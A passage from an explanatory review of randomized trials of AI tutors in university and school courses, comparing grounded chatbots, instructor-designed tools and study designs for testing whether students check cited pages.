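Students who used only BLADE averaged 70.3%, those who used only the materials 66.3%, those who used neither 66.1%, and those who used both 62.1%. After adjusting for the quiz, the assigned condition and differences between students, Jayaweera and colleagues estimate that students scored 15 points lower when they used both than when they used BLADE alone (p = 0.023). This doesn't show what caused the gap.

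The researchers decided which resources each group could use, but the students chose which ones to open. A student who doesn't understand BLADE's explanation may open the textbook as well, and would probably have scored lower anyway, while one who finds the quiz easy has little reason to use both. The adjustment accounts for students who do badly on all three quizzes, but not for a strong student who gets stuck on one topic. Jayaweera and colleagues suggest this explanation, and also suggest that combining two sources may be mentally demanding.

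The high average for students who used only BLADE has the same weakness. Among students who had access to both BLADE and the materials, the 11 who used only the materials had the highest average, 75.0%, compared with 74.0% for those who used only BLADE.

This matters for citations because a student who opens page 212 to check an answer is using both the tutor and the book. To find out whether checking helps or harms students, researchers would have to ask a random half of them to check each answer against the book, then compare the two halves, keeping students who ignored the request in the half they were assigned to.

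### The University of Maryland trial

A much larger trial produced worse results. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in fall 2025. The recruitment notice, *AI Pilot Research Study*, invited instructors who taught one section of a course that colleagues also taught. The researchers randomly assigned 15 instructors to add a chatbot, the Virtual Study Assistant, to their course websites and the other 15 to teach as usual.

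Among sections of the same course, access to the chatbot lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile if grades follow a bell curve. Participation on the course website, which includes discussion posts, assignments and quizzes, fell by 0.90 standard deviations. Students also viewed fewer pages and were active on fewer days, and their homework scores didn't improve. The estimated loss in final grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students as for others.

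The evidence is weaker when the comparison includes sections of merely similar courses. The estimated loss is then 0.27 standard deviations. Another version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, estimates it at 0.29 and reports P < 0.10, which conventionally means the result missed the usual 0.05 cut-off.

The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and used RAG to draw on materials the instructor had selected. Accounts differ on how strictly it kept to them. Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, describes it as "primarily" drawing on each course's online materials. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, calls it more or less ChatGPT with instructions to use course materials for context. The University of Maryland's *Your Favorite Prof Backed by a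 Bot*, an undated article about the university's class chatbots, says they draw only on material the instructor chose. The safest reading is that the chatbot had access to the course text and an instruction to use it, which is looser than a rule to use nothing else. A critical blog post, *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026), reports that the chatbot also gave citations and links to points in lecture recordings.

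### A large effect from little use

Only about 15% of the students with access used the chatbot, and about 40% of those users had a single session. Most use was in one or two science and technology courses, around exam dates. Students mainly treated the chatbot as a source of answers. Of their requests, 73.8% sought information, explanations or solutions, 11.3% were for practice or test preparation, and 0.7% asked for feedback on their own work. The chatbot answered directly by default. It also had a mode that guided students towards the answer, but only two instructors had it switched on at the end of the term.

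Students used the chatbot so little that its answers probably didn't cause the lower grades. Suppose 15% of students in the sections of the same course used it and accounted for the whole loss. Their grades would have to fall by an average of 0.37 / 0.15, or about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. A session or two before an exam could hardly do that. The University of Maryland's summary of the results, *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, reports that the findings held even for students who had access but never used the chatbot.

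This could happen in several ways. Liu and colleagues write that readers must consider the wider AI environment. Students could already use ChatGPT and similar tools, and seeing a chatbot on the course website may have led them to think the instructor approved of these tools. Instructors may also have taught differently because they expected the chatbot to answer questions.

The gap may also reflect differences between instructors. The researchers assigned instructors, not students, so the comparison is between two groups of 15 instructors. A few strict graders in one group could lower its average grade, and instructors who put fewer activities online would lower recorded participation. The large number of students (2,379) doesn't remove this problem, since everyone in a section has the same instructor. Bartanen, an education professor, expected almost no effect from a tool that so few students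 used, and considers many of the paper's main claims unsupported or wrong.

Provost Jennifer King Rice, a co-author of the paper, told Palmer that the study gave no clear findings. The university has delayed making the chatbot more widely available. Its summary warns that giving students access isn't a teaching method in itself, but doesn't conclude that AI tutors are harmful.

The trial can't show whether grounding helped or harmed students, because the control group had no chatbot instead of an ungrounded one, and most students in the other group never saw an answer. It does show that a chatbot built on a course's own materials may attract few users. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) also found low use in two trials with elementary students. Nearly half of the children assigned to use an AI literacy platform on their own never did so, even in sessions set aside for it.

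Use may be higher when teachers assign the work. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes another study by the Maryland researcher, in which 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona had access to an AI mathematics tutor called Goblins. Teachers chose the problems, and half the students solved at least two a week. Those students scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all, but they may simply have been more motivated.

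### Tools designed by instructors

The largest of these trials, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), found that AI helped. It included 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics, including statistics. Instructors designed their own AI tools with technical support, and the researchers randomly chose which classes would introduce the tools at once and which would wait a term.

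The tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.32 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59. The estimate is 0.26 when every class counts equally, regardless of its size. The researchers compared each class with its own results from earlier terms, so a consistently strict grader wouldn't distort the estimate. Engagement and course ratings didn't change detectably.

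The gain can't be credited to grounding, because the tools varied so much. Nineteen classes had chatbots that coached students with guiding questions, 18 had chatbots that tutored them through practice and feedback, and 25 had tools for finding course materials and handling logistics. Others used simulations or role-play, and classes combined three functions on average. Most instructors required students to attempt a problem before getting an answer. The trial was too small to separate the effects of these designs.

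Students' comments suggest that a link to the course matters to some of them, but practice matters to more. Of the 1,414 students who described what they valued, 49.2% mentioned practice and exam preparation and 23.2% mentioned content tailored to the course. Of the 1,157 who suggested improvements, 20.1% wanted a closer match with the course and 10.5% wanted more accurate answers.

A smaller trial tested a RAG tutor directly, though again without an ungrounded version for comparison. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning*, students in an introductory marketing course had either the tutor or conventional teaching. The groups didn't differ significantly in performance, interest or confidence in their own ability. Among students who had the tutor, those who used it more often did no better.

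### Supplied answers and teaching design

A teacher can also ground the tutor in worked solutions to the exercises, or in hints to pass on to students. This should reduce mistakes, but it often comes with a change in teaching method, such as an instruction to give hints instead of answers. If students then learn more, the reason could be either the added material or the change in method.

The trial by Bastani and colleagues in Turkish high schools shows why the teaching method matters. According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, students who practised with ChatGPT solved 48% more problems correctly than students who practised alone, but scored 17% lower on a later test without it. More right answers during practice didn't lead to more learning, and a tutor that gives out a teacher's correct solutions on request could have the same effect. Liu and colleagues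 cite this trial among the evidence that safeguards designed for tutoring may reduce the loss of learning.

Another well-known trial, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025), compared an AI tutor with a class in which students worked actively on problems. According to Potkalitsky's *What Are We Buying When We Buy an AI Tutor?*, 194 students each learned one topic in class and another at home with the tutor, and learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. But the two lessons differed in setting, pace and type of help, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any text or solutions the tutor used.

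Researchers could separate the two effects by testing four versions of one tutor: full answers or only hints, each with and without the teacher's solutions. If the solutions help mainly by preventing the model's mistakes, they should improve both the full-answer and hint-only tutors, and help more in subjects where the model makes more mistakes. A model that can already solve every exercise might gain little from them.

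Two trials kept the tutor the same and changed only how students worked with it. The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026) describes a study of nearly 800 Taiwanese high-school students learning Python. All had a tutor designed not to give away answers. Half worked through a fixed sequence of problems, and the other half worked on problems that software made easier or harder based on their progress. The students with adjusted problems did better in the final exam. Because everyone had the same tutor, the gain came from the choice of practice problems, not from better explanations or more accurate sources.

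The other trial tested whether students should read before they ask. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, had 334 university students prepare for an exam with textbook material. Some also had a tutor based on GPT-4, a model from 2023, either from the start or only after ten minutes of reading. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students who had it from the start scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read first. Locking the tutor until students have read page 212 may therefore not help them learn.

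A general chatbot that isn't tied to a course text can produce a similar gain. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave undergraduates off-the-shelf AI while they learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay. The students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test they took without AI, and the gain was still there a week later. A more closely grounded chatbot might have done better or worse.

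### Whether students check the answers

Citations protect students only if they open the cited pages and notice when a page doesn't support the answer. Some teachers warn students to check. For example, *HokieBot*, a course page at Virginia Tech, tells students to verify details or ask the chatbot to name and quote its source. Verifying is the better check, because a chatbot can quote a page exactly and still misinterpret it.

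A beginner may not notice the mistake, though, and the page number makes the answer look already checked. One student in the 19-university trial said of tools built around the class content that "it increased my trust." That trust is useful if such tools make fewer mistakes. But if students check less as they trust more, they could still believe more of the errors that remain. Ratings aren't enough to settle this, since even the educators in Levonian and colleagues' survey didn't prefer the most closely grounded answers.

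Students may lose another way of catching errors. In the Maryland trial, students who used the chatbot were more likely than nonusers in the same classes to report asking their instructors fewer questions about the course. Of the 25 instructors Li and colleagues interviewed, 24% noticed changes in how students used human help, and one reported fewer emails about logistics and fewer visits to office hours. Asking the chatbot about a deadline saves time, but a student who misreads a p-value and asks only the chatbot may keep a misconception that a teacher would likely have corrected.

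A developer can begin by logging how often students open citations and whether they open more when the answer is wrong. A click is weak evidence of checking, because a student may read only the heading of the cited page. A better test would be to ask students to mark any sentence in an answer that the cited page doesn't support. Researchers would plant errors in some answers and correct them at the end of the session so that no student left believing them.

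To measure the effect of the citation itself, researchers could show every student the same false answer, add "p. 212" for a randomly chosen half, and compare the share of each group that accepts the answer. If half the students accept it without a page number, researchers would need about 385 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. They could test the same students a week later, without the tutor, to see whether those who had opened the page understood p-values better. For a fair comparison, they would have to choose at random which students to ask to open it.
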